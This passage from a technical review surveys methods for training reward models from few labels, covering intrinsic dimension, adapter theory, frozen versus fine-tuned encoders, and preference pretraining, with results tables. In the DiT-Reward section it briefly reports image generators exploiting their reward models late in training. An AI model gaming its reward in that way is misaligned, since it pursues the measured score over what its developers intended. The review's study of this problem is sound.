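The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the random weights from which pretraining started. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive this for a simple linear network in which each input has its own hidden and output weights. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layer let fine-tuning reuse old features and refine them, which helps when the new task needs only some of those features. The starting weights also affected accuracy in image classifiers and in small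 networks trained on arithmetic. However, a builder who downloads a pretrained model cannot change the weights from which its pretraining started.

### Intrinsic dimension

Fine-tuning fewer weights can also limit the damage. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) adapted a small reward model for closing a drawer, using 200 simulated preferences for closing it from the right. After full fine-tuning, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow range of situations, and a policy trained on it could push the table instead. With rank-16 LoRA corrections, the model learned the new preference while preserving the original reward.

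To explain why so few weights might be enough, they cite the idea of intrinsic dimension. This is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training can reach a satisfactory result. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measure it by writing the model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ contains the D pretrained weights, z contains d adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random map from d numbers to D. Each number in z moves the weights along one random direction. Training starts at z = 0, which is the pretrained model, and changes only z. The researchers repeat this for many values of d and record the smallest that reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning reaches 85%, for example, the threshold is 76.5%.

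They applied a version that also learns a scale for each layer to BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models from 2018 and 2019. The tasks were to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases and whether two questions mean the same:

| Model | Paraphrases (3,700 labels) | Questions (363,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
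| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The larger model in each family needed fewer adjustable numbers. The same trend appeared across a wider set of models, but their training also differed. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and found that the intrinsic dimension of six tasks fell as pretraining continued.

A counting argument connects this to labels. If each of the d numbers can take r values, training can choose among only r^d predictors. A single predictor's error rate on n labeled examples typically differs from its true error rate by about 1/√n. The largest such difference among r^d predictors is about √(d log r / n). With r fixed, this gives

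error on new examples ≤ error on labeled examples + C√(d/n)

where C is a constant. The total number of weights, D, does not appear. Keeping the last term the same requires labels in proportion to d, so lowering the intrinsic dimension from 896 to 207 would reduce the labels needed by a factor of 4.3.

However, this bound is far too loose to show that 40 labels are enough. Even with C = 1, the last term would be √(207/40), or about 2.3, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound also covers only models trained through the random map, and Aghajanyan and colleagues leave open whether ordinary fine-tuning behaves the same way. The 90% threshold is lenient too. If guessing gives 50% accuracy and full fine-tuning gives 80%, a model at the threshold reaches only 72%, missing more than a quarter of the gain over guessing. The measurements come from sentence classification, so it remains untested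 whether larger reward models have lower intrinsic dimensions.

More recently, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) also found that larger models need fewer adjustable parameters to get close to their best performance, but showed that the number depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on school math problems from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters, while supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached 83%. But training used 7,500 problems, so a small update did not mean a small training set.

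*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) finds that the measured intrinsic dimension can depend on settings such as the learning rate, and that sparse networks often need fewer adjustable weights than networks trained along random directions. Random directions work poorly in larger models, so *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses LoRA to measure intrinsic dimension instead. Its values are not directly comparable to those for BERT and RoBERTa.

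### Caulking

In Du and colleagues' bound, more pretraining data reduce one part of the error, but the part due to target labels remains k/n. Scaling studies suggest that better pretrained models also need fewer target labels. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) look for conditions that guarantee this.

They split the pretrained model into an encoder and a head, keep both fixed, and train a small function, the adapter, between them:

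score = head(adapter(encoder(episode)))

A pretrained model is called "caulkable" if some adapter can fill the gap between its two parts well enough to reproduce the true reward. Suppose a predictor has learned to judge cup placement from a camera on the wall, and the robot now has a camera on its wrist. If the encoder's features for the new view are a simple transformation of those for the old view, the adapter has to learn only that transformation, and the predictor doesn't need labels to relearn what good placement is.

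How fast the error falls depends on how simple the adapter is. Suppose an adapter with J weights can come within about J^(−β) of the ideal one, so a larger β means that fewer weights are enough. If the head changes its score at most in proportion to a change in its input, the squared error from using too small an adapter is about J^(−2β). Fitting J weights to n labels adds about J/n, as for a linear head. The two are equal when J = n^(1/(2β+1)), which gives, up to constants and logarithms,

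excess squared error ≈ n^(−2β/(2β+1))

With β = 0.5, the error falls as 1/√n, so reducing it by a factor of four takes 16 times as many labels, or 640 instead of 40. With β = 2, the error falls as n^(−0.8), and the same reduction takes about 226 labels. So if more pretraining data make simpler adapters sufficient, the error falls faster as labels are added, though always more slowly than 1/n.

The theorem assumes that the ideal adapter leaves only a small error, that the labels lie in a bounded range, and that their noise has no heavy tails. Ratings on a fixed scale and success labels satisfy the assumptions about range and noise, and a linear head satisfies the condition on how the score changes. No one has tested whether simple adapters exist for reward models. Fukuchi and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that more pretraining data make adapters simpler, and they leave open how to pretrain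 a model so that this happens.

The framework keeps the pretrained head, so it fits best when the pretrained model is already a reward predictor. A builder who adds a new head to a language model has no pretrained reward head to keep. The theorem assumes training on individual labels with squared error, so it does not cover Bradley-Terry comparisons. It also does not directly cover LoRA, which changes many layers instead of inserting one adapter. The guaranteed exponent is half as large for classifying episodes as successes or failures.

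In a small experiment, Fukuchi and colleagues adapted two image classifiers, with 26 million and 68 million weights, to clip art. The larger one did best with a one-layer adapter, while the smaller one needed a deeper adapter. A similar pattern appeared when they connected image encoders of two sizes to a language model. These results are consistent with the idea that better models need simpler adapters. But the experiments varied the adapter's depth, not the number of target labels, so they do not test whether the larger models needed fewer labels.

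### Complexity minimization

*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proposes a pretraining method designed specifically to reduce the number of target labels needed. Using labeled data from several source tasks, the method estimates how complex a head each task would need on top of a candidate encoder. It then chooses the encoder that minimizes the largest of these estimates.

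A larger head can always fit the labels better, so the fit alone does not show how large a head a task needs. The researchers use Lepski's method, a statistical procedure from 1991, which chooses the smallest head for which switching to any larger one changes the predictions no more than noise would explain. For example, if going from 5 to 10 weights changes the predictions substantially, but going from 10 to any larger number changes them only slightly, the method chooses 10. After pretraining, the builder uses the same procedure to choose a head for the target task.

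For M labeled examples per source task and n target labels, they prove that the excess squared error is at most about

(n / log n)^(−β* + c/(log M)^γ)

where β* is the best exponent that any of the candidate encoders allows across the tasks, c is a constant, and γ is between 0 and 1. As M grows, the exponent approaches its ideal value and the error falls faster with n. But the approach can be very slow. Even with γ = 1, raising M from a thousand to a million only halves the guaranteed gap between the two exponents, and halving it again would take a trillion examples per task.

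Unlike the caulking theorem, this result covers the whole process from pretraining to the target task. It requires the error due to the head's limited size to fall as a power of that size. The source tasks must be numerous and varied enough to represent the target task, and the noise must not have heavy tails. Bounded reward labels satisfy the noise condition, but the other two conditions are untested for reward models.

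The theorem also requires the set of candidate encoders to be limited in two technical senses. Fukuchi and colleagues do not know of a concrete set that satisfies both, so it is unknown whether the theorem applies to any actual neural network. It covers only regression, and because it relies on labeled source tasks, it cannot explain why pretraining on unlabeled text or video reduces the number of labels needed.

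The researchers tested a simpler version of the idea by adding a penalty on the size of the network's weights to four existing methods for learning from many tasks. They pretrained image encoders on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another, varying the amount of data in both stages. The penalty reduced the error for a given number of target labels. This result supports favoring simpler models during pretraining, but the experiment did not use the estimation procedure from the theorem.

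## Experiments comparing frozen features with fine-tuning

In experiments on reward models for text and images, fine-tuning sometimes does better than a frozen encoder and sometimes worse. The outcome depends on how many comparisons are available, what they compare, and how closely new episodes resemble those in the comparisons.

### Chatbot responses at three label counts

The experiments in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* used Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of comparisons between chatbot responses. The base model was Gemma-2B-it, a chatbot with about two billion weights. One reward model kept it frozen and trained a small nonlinear head, a second fine-tuned it together with a new linear head, and a third added a regularization term to the fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model ordered correctly:

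| Training comparisons | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Regularized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Regularized | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
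| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Regularized | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

The Unified-Feedback column uses held-out comparisons from the training collection. The other two test sets are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning their prompts and responses differ from those in training. HHH-Alignment tests for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers.

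With 8,000 comparisons, fine-tuning gained 3.9 points on familiar data and lost 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. It made no real difference on MT-Bench. The loss fits the theory of feature distortion, but HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so a 3.7-point loss is roughly eight comparisons. The settings listed for the main experiments use rank-32 LoRA, so "fine-tuned" probably means LoRA rather than full fine-tuning.

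Fifty times as many labels raised the frozen model's accuracy on familiar data by only 1.6 points, an example of approximation error. The fine-tuned model kept improving, and with 40,000 comparisons it outperformed the frozen model on all three tests.

The regularized model keeps the layer that predicts the next word and places the reward head beside it, so both use the same features. Training minimizes

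loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

with α = 0.01. In the simplest version, the text loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the preferred response. A change to the features might help order the training comparisons but ruin the model's ability to write such responses, and the text loss penalizes it. The encoder can still adapt, as long as it remains a working language model.

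The regularized model needed far fewer labels than ordinary fine-tuning. With 8,000 comparisons, it did better on all three tests than ordinary fine-tuning did with 40,000. With 40,000, it beat ordinary fine-tuning with 400,000 on both out-of-distribution tests and came within 0.6 points of it on familiar data.

Regularization also improved best-of-N selection. The researchers trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons, used them to choose among up to 405 responses, and scored the choices with a separate reward model that stood in for human judges. On this scale, zero is the score without selection. With a base model of seven billion weights, the chosen responses averaged about 1.5 with regularization and 0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

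### Reading a middle layer

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier layer of the encoder can be a better input to the head than the last layer, which is the usual choice. The encoders are frozen Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text as input and have between 2 and 32 billion weights. The head averages the features of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response and takes a weighted sum of the result. For the smallest model, the head has 2,048 trainable weights.

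Each training comparison pairs a caption with a damaged copy, with the original labeled as preferred, so no human judged the pairs. About two thirds of the copies change details, such as the color of a fence. The rest shuffle the sentences, attach the end of another caption, or use the caption of a different image. A simple program can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

The researchers chose the layer that did best on Multimodal RewardBench, which has 4,711 human-labeled comparisons. These labels count toward the total, although the researchers did not use them to train the head.

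The best layer was 4 below the top in the 2-billion-weight model, 6 below in the 4-billion model, and 12 below in the two larger ones. In the 4-billion model, moving the head from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points, to 63.3%, in the five benchmark categories used to compare heads. Some of this gain may come from choosing the layer on the same benchmark. VL-RewardBench gives a fairer estimate because it wasn't used to choose the layer. The gain there was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on comparisons that test for hallucinations, which are claims about things the image doesn't show. One likely reason is that the last layers convert the model's internal representation into a prediction of the next word and lose some information useful for judging.

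The head on the largest model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 65.8% as a judge. But a linear head does not extract all the information in the encoder. On a third benchmark, the same Qwen model reached 64.6% when it compared the responses in words, while the head reached 59.9%.

With the layer fixed, training settings hardly mattered. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate and two other settings, and choosing among them changed the benchmark result by 0.03 points. The mathematics suggests why. With frozen features and a penalty on the size of the weights, the loss has a single minimum, at which the head satisfies

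w = (β/λ) × average of [σ(−β w·d) × d]

Here d is the feature vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, λ is the strength of the penalty, and β is a fixed scale. The factor σ(−β w·d) is the probability that the head still gives to the wrong order. The head is therefore a weighted average of feature differences, with the most weight on the pairs it gets wrong. The researchers' optimizer does not minimize exactly this loss, so the formula only approximates their heads. It still explains why the choice of comparisons matters much more than the choice of settings.

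### When unfreezing helped

Li and colleagues also trained the smallest model on 15,000 comparisons from RLAIF-V, a public dataset in which an AI model judged responses about images. With the encoder frozen, accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 57.7%. Fully fine-tuning the language part raised it to 68.6%. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 67.2% to 72.7% on a version of VL-RewardBench from which the researchers had removed comparisons that overlapped with the training data.

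A linear head trained on frozen features from 15,000 caption pairs reached 68.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, almost matching the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on held-out pairs from each training set helps explain this. The heads trained on frozen features ordered 82% to 92% of the caption pairs correctly but only 55% of the RLAIF-V pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning raised the 55% to 64%. Evidently, a linear head can use the frozen features to tell whether a caption fits its image, but not to detect what separates the RLAIF-V responses. The captions were also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, so the same number of pairs gave the head more text to learn from.

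### Equal benchmark scores, different rewards

Two heads can do about equally well on a benchmark and still reward different things. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to rank their caption pairs by how much the damage lowered the score. They trained one head on the 15,000 pairs with the largest drops and another on the 15,000 with the smallest. In the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the first head scored 60.3% and the second 59.7%. On hallucinations in VL-RewardBench, the first scored 78.4% and the second 72.0%, but on reasoning the second did better, with 63.4% to the first's 56.8%.

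CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words, so in 43% of all the pairs the damage was entirely past CLIP's limit. The second head's pairs came from this group. The two heads may therefore differ in which part of a response affects their scores, as well as in the kind of mistake they catch.

A reward head can inherit errors from its encoder, as happened with response length. Most of the damaged captions are as long as the originals, so the comparisons contain little information about how length should affect the reward. One category of Multimodal RewardBench depends heavily on length. After training on the same pairs, the head on the 2-billion-weight model scored 99.8% in that category, and the head on the 8-billion-weight model scored 18.7%. In repeated runs, the reward tended to fall with length for the smaller model and rise with length for the larger one.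 Comparisons do little to determine the weight of a feature that barely varies within them, so whether the head favored long answers depended on the encoder.

Benchmark accuracy also did not predict how well a head chose among candidates. A Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights wrote 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images. The most common answer was right 66.8% of the time. The head on the 2-billion-weight model chose a right answer 77.6% of the time and the head on the 8-billion-weight model 74.0%, even though the larger model had scored better in the five benchmark categories. The answer to which a 2-billion-weight model gave the highest probability was right 76.0% of the time, and this method needed no training.

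The heads didn't help with captions. The 2-billion model mentioned an object missing from the image in 34.6% of its captions when it always chose the most probable next token. When the 8-billion head selected from 16 captions, the rate was 37.6%, while a perfect selector would have reached 6.6%. The heads could distinguish a caption from a copy with one planted mistake at least 93% of the time, but they couldn't identify the most accurate of 16 real captions.

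The researchers then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of the generators' own outputs. In each pair, an automatic check had found one output right and the other wrong. This lowered the share of captions with a missing object by 5.1 points compared with ordinary output. On VL-RewardBench, the new head scored 61.5%, down from 67.9%. The same check both labeled the captions and measured success, so the result shows fewer missing objects but not better captions in general. Still, it suggests that an expert with little time should compare episodes from the policy that the predictor will score.

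### Image generators as encoders

In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an image generator with 8.1 billion weights that learned to turn noise into pictures matching a text prompt. To score a picture, they compress it into the generator's internal format, add a little noise because the generator never trained on clean images, and run it through the network with its prompt. A small nonlinear head then computes the score from the average features of four layers.

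Their training data combines five public sources of human preferences between images. Accuracy on four benchmarks was:

| Generator | Encoder | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion weights | Fully fine-tuned | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| 8.1 billion weights | Frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| 8.1 billion weights | Fully fine-tuned | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

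Fine-tuning the larger generator instead of freezing it raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.5 points. Freezing it lowered accuracy about as much as replacing it with a fine-tuned generator less than a third of its size. The frozen features were still useful. They reached 72.3% on HPDv3, far above chance, although the generator had been trained to make images rather than judge them. The researchers did not vary the number of preference labels, so the results do not show whether fine-tuning would also be more accurate with a few hundred.

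The middle layers of the network again gave the best accuracy. A head on a single frozen layer scored 58.7% on HPDv3 at the first of the 38 layers and 72.0% at the 25th, and accuracy fell near the last layers.

Yang and colleagues also used the fully fine-tuned DiT-Reward model as the reward for training an image generator. They compared it with HPSv3, a reward model trained on the same preference data but built from a vision-language model. Two AI judges gave higher overall ratings to the generator trained with DiT-Reward at all 18 checkpoints. Late in training, both generators began to exploit their reward models. The one trained with HPSv3 produced images with overly strong colors and contrast, while the one trained with DiT-Reward produced dull colors and stray faces and followed the prompt less closely. Since the preference data were the same, the different errors most likely come from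 the different encoders.

### Linear heads on language models

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, found a much weaker signal in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs its layers four times for each token. The labels came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two chatbot replies. After training on 32,000 comparisons, a linear head on the frozen model picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. A small nonlinear network reached 64.9%. Always picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time.

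An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% for a linear head and 95.2% for a larger evaluator, but Kirin has withdrawn both figures. The evaluator saw both replies together, and in the original test the preferred one always came first. It had learned to favor the first reply, so reversing the order in a rerun cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. Kirin had also tested the linear head on examples derived from the head's training pairs. A second version of the paper fixed these mistakes but cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ, so the replies became identical in 7.7% of the test pairs.

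Kirin also withdrew the evidence that the model represents preference as a relation between two replies rather than as a quality of each. A linear head cannot distinguish between these two possibilities, because it always compares two replies by subtracting their separate scores.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) compared the two approaches with only 500 labeled comparisons. On a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, a linear head on frozen features scored higher than a LoRA-trained classifier on HH-RLHF (57.7% to 56.5%) and UltraFeedback (62.1% to 57.2%), but lower on Nectar (75.3% to 85.5%). UltraFeedback and Nectar are collections of chatbot responses with preference labels from AI models.

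The low figures for HH-RLHF partly reflect noise in its labels. Galatolo and Beloucif report that people agree on only about 63% of its pairs, and they treat this as a ceiling on accuracy. The true ceiling could be higher. If all pairs were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each person chooses the more popular reply about 75% of the time, so a predictor that always chose that reply would match about 75% of the labels. The ceiling would be 63% only if some pairs were obvious to everyone and people chose at random on the rest. Kirin's 64.9% suggests that the ceiling is between 63% and 75%.

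Galatolo and Beloucif then used the head in the same way as the robot's reward predictor. In a method they call label propagation, the head learns from up to 500 labeled pairs and labels as many as 50,000 others, and a chatbot trains on the resulting data. They trained the chatbots mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot from comparisons without a separate reward model. For four of five base models on HH-RLHF, an AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with propagated labels to the one trained directly on the same 500 comparisons.

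To measure how many labels propagation saved, the researchers trained models directly on larger sets of real labels. For most base models, direct training overtook propagation at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, so propagation reduced the number needed by a factor of about two to five. Propagation did not work with very few labels. In tests with 10 to 1,000 labeled pairs, the chatbots began to improve only after about 100 pairs.

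In Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, the encoder is the same language model that wrote the answer. Their method, SWIFT, uses linear functions of the model's features to give each token t a reward r_t and a weight g_t between 0 and 1. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

The token weights let a few decisive tokens, such as those around the final result, count more than the rest. SWIFT trains about 270,000 parameters for a model that has 8 billion.

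The labels record whether an answer is correct. Each dataset has 48,000 labels, one for each of 8 answers to 6,000 questions, but a computer can produce them all from 6,000 reference solutions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, best-of-N selection with SWIFT gave a correct answer 57.5% of the time, averaged over three generators and three values of N. A reward model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on the same data, reached 51.1%. On the easier problems of GSM8K, SWIFT led by only 0.6 percentage points.

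This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the fine-tuned model started from different pretrained weights and received only the text as input. The generator's own features may also reflect its uncertainty during generation, which the text doesn't show directly. But using these features requires a separate head for each generator.

### Encoders that had already learned preferences

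A frozen encoder may already have learned from many preference labels. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first used LoRA to train Qwen3 models as ordinary reward models on 95,017 comparisons. They then froze the models and fitted five linear heads, for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, to scores from two larger AI models on 9,400 of the same pairs. The final reward is the average of the five heads' outputs. With an encoder of 8 billion weights, accuracy averaged 68.1% over four benchmarks.

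The design shows that several heads that need little compute can share one encoder. However, 9,400 pairs might not be enough for an encoder without preference training, since this one had already learned from ten times as many. Wang and colleagues describe ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that also fits linear heads to an encoder after preference training.

Many of the other encoders fall between these two cases. Gemma-2B-it, the Qwen3-VL models and the models behind SWIFT are all instruction-tuned, and developers often use preference data at that stage. Li and colleagues describe their method as free of human preference labels, which applies to the head's training but not necessarily to the encoder's.

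For common preferences, the earlier tuning seems to make little difference. Kirin used the flawed protocol of the second version and measured accuracies of 55.5% for the base Ouro model, 56.5% for the Thinking version and 57.0% for a version with further reinforcement learning. Galatolo and Beloucif also found similar accuracy before and after preference training in three model families.

Tuning a model into a chatbot may make its features less useful for predicting less common preferences. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds. The average features of preferred and rejected responses differed clearly in pretrained models, but much less or not at all in the standard tuned versions. A reward predictor for an expert with unusual standards might therefore work better with features from the base model than from its chatbot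 version.

### Choosing between the two

The next table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when researchers adapted the encoder of a text or vision-language model instead of freezing it. A negative number means freezing did better.

| Training comparisons | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | HH-RLHF | −1.2 | not tested |
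| 500 | UltraFeedback | −4.9 | not tested |
| 500 | Nectar | +10.2 | not tested |
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | +3.9 | −3.7 and +0.1 |
| 15,000 | RLAIF-V | +8.6 | +10.9 and +5.5 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | +4.9 | +1.7 and +0.9 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | +8.3 | +7.0 and +1.7 |

With 8,000 or more comparisons, fine-tuning the encoder helped in every experiment on test data similar to the training data, but with 500 the result depended on the dataset. None of these experiments compared the two approaches with 40 labels. Freezing is the safer starting point with so few, since fine-tuning has little data to learn from, but the label propagation results suggest that even a head trained on frozen features may perform poorly.

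With a few hundred labels or more, a builder can test which approach suits the task. If the accuracy of a head trained on frozen features has leveled off, as it did on Unified-Feedback, or barely beats guessing, as on RLAIF-V, the features are probably limiting it. The builder can try fine-tuning, preferably with something like the text loss.

Trying other layers takes much less compute than fine-tuning, so it makes sense to do that first. The frozen model in the Unified-Feedback experiments used the last layer, and a better layer might have closed part of the gap with the fine-tuned model.

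Choosing a layer also takes labels, however, and 15 held-out comparisons are too few to distinguish a gain of 5.8 points from chance. A fixed rule for choosing layers needs no labels. Galatolo and Beloucif use three layers around the middle of the network. Guo and colleagues found that a head using four layers, from the middle to the top of a 32-layer model, averaged 74.5% on math problems, compared with 74.6% for a head using all of them. Such rules should lose little accuracy, because Li and colleagues found that several layers around the best one do about as well.

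## Experiments that pretrain on cheap preference data first

A language model learns to predict words, so it still has to learn from the expert's labels which answers are better. Preference pretraining teaches it part of this beforehand. After ordinary language pretraining, the reward model trains on many cheap comparisons, such as pairs of forum answers with different vote counts. The expert's labels are then used to adapt a model that can already score answers.

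Without this middle stage, even a pretrained language model may need many labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) went straight from language pretraining to human comparisons. They got good results with 5,000 comparisons for continuing text in a certain style. For summarization they used 60,000, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The human judges liked these summaries, possibly because they were judging by simple rules of thumb.

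### Forum votes and reverted edits

Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the three-stage recipe in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They collected 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, and treated the text with more votes as better. They took another 1.4 million pairs from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, treating the restored version as better.

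They then fine-tuned models of 13 million to 52 billion weights on seven smaller datasets covering summaries, commonsense reasoning and ethical judgments. With 500 target pairs, preference pretraining clearly raised average accuracy for models above about one billion weights, but it didn't help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models gained less.

This gain could have come from training on more forum text rather than from the comparisons. Askell and colleagues checked by training some models only to imitate the better text in each pair, and these did about as well as models without preference pretraining. Models trained only on the comparisons did better with few target labels, but fell behind models without preference pretraining as labels were added. Combining the two losses helped consistently. The researchers suspect that models learn shallow features such as length from comparisons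 alone, and that the imitation loss counteracts this. The text loss used to regularize reward models in the Unified-Feedback experiments works in a similar way.

Preference pretraining can also teach an ordering that the expert doesn't share. Askell and colleagues demonstrated this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order of preference. They pretrained models on versions of the order with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then fine-tuned them on the original. Models pretrained with more swaps needed more comparisons from the original order, and with enough swaps they did worse than a model with no preference pretraining.

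To reduce this problem, they made two copies of each answer in the forum pairs, labeled one "good" and the other "bad", and trained the model to prefer the copy with the right label. The model then had to tell good answers from bad ones without learning a detailed ranking. Pretraining on these labeled copies instead of the original pairs raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000.

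### Fifteen million pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied the effect of enlarging the middle stage. They first trained separate models of 7 billion weights on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons between chatbot responses, the Stack Exchange model scored 84.4%, the Reddit model 77.0% and the Quora model 69.0%. A model trained only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%. Much of what the model learned was therefore not specific to a topic.

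They then trained Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, and measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

- Adversarial tests contain well-written responses that are wrong, incomplete or off topic. The loss fell steadily with more training pairs at every model size.
- Objective tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, in areas such as code and mathematics. The 1.5-billion model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion model improved on all six.
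- Subjective tests record the preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose, at every size.

Style explains part of the difference on subjective tests. Early in training, WorldPM ordered 82% of held-out forum pairs correctly when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Further training mainly improved the second figure, so the model relied less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favor long, heavily formatted responses, so a model that relies less on style matches their choices less often. But even after correcting statistically for length and formatting, more pretraining pairs did not improve the subjective results. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and these judges also disagree about other things.

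How much pretraining helped also depended on the judge. When the 72-billion-parameter model picked the best of 256 responses, its picks scored highest on AlpacaEval after 0.6 million training pairs, while on Arena-Hard they kept improving until about 10 million. Both benchmarks use an AI judge, but Arena-Hard's instructions call for concise answers, which WorldPM preferred more as training continued.

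### How much the target labels gain

WorldPM's developers fine-tuned it on three preference datasets and compared the results with fine-tuning the original Qwen models. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators, UltraFeedback provided about 100,000, and RLHFlow has about 800,000. The table gives the average gain from preference pretraining, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Tests | 7B model, 7,000 labels | 7B, 100,000 | 7B, 800,000 | 72B model, 7,000 labels | 72B, 100,000 | 72B, 800,000 |
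|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

In every row, the gain is largest with 7,000 labels. On the objective tests, the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with preference pretraining and 7,000 labels. Without it, the model averaged 69.7% with 7,000 labels, 72.2% with 100,000 and 78.1% with 800,000. Preference pretraining therefore raised the average more than moving from the 7,000 labels to the 100,000 did, but less than moving to the 800,000 did.

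The datasets differ in more than size, so these figures don't cleanly measure label efficiency. Trained people labeled HelpSteer2, AI models labeled UltraFeedback, and the prompts differ too. Training on subsets of a single dataset would have separated the effect of the number of labels from that of their source.

The benefit also carried over to reinforcement learning. Using in-house preference labels, the researchers trained a chatbot with two versions of a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the chatbot's score on an in-house coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1. Its AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 90.9 to 91.0.

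### Unlabeled responses

The middle stage can use unlabeled pairs of responses instead of votes. *GRAM* trains a language model to write two different responses to a prompt, without telling it which is better. This teaches the model how responses to the same prompt can vary. The model then learns from labeled pairs to pick the better response.

The cleanest test used 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries. A reward model without the extra pretraining reached 56.5% accuracy. Pretraining on 100,000 unlabeled pairs of general responses raised this to 71.6%. Accuracy was 67.4% when the researchers removed everything related to summarization from those pairs, and 74.7% when they used only pairs of summaries. So even unrelated responses helped, but responses from the target task helped considerably more. For the cup robot, this suggests pretraining on its own unlabeled episodes if possible.

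*GRAM* also reports that a reward model trained on 3,000 summarization labels reached 75.6%, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. However, the first model had already trained on 400,000 labeled comparisons from Unified-Feedback, some of which probably concerned summaries.

### Web text as a source of comparisons

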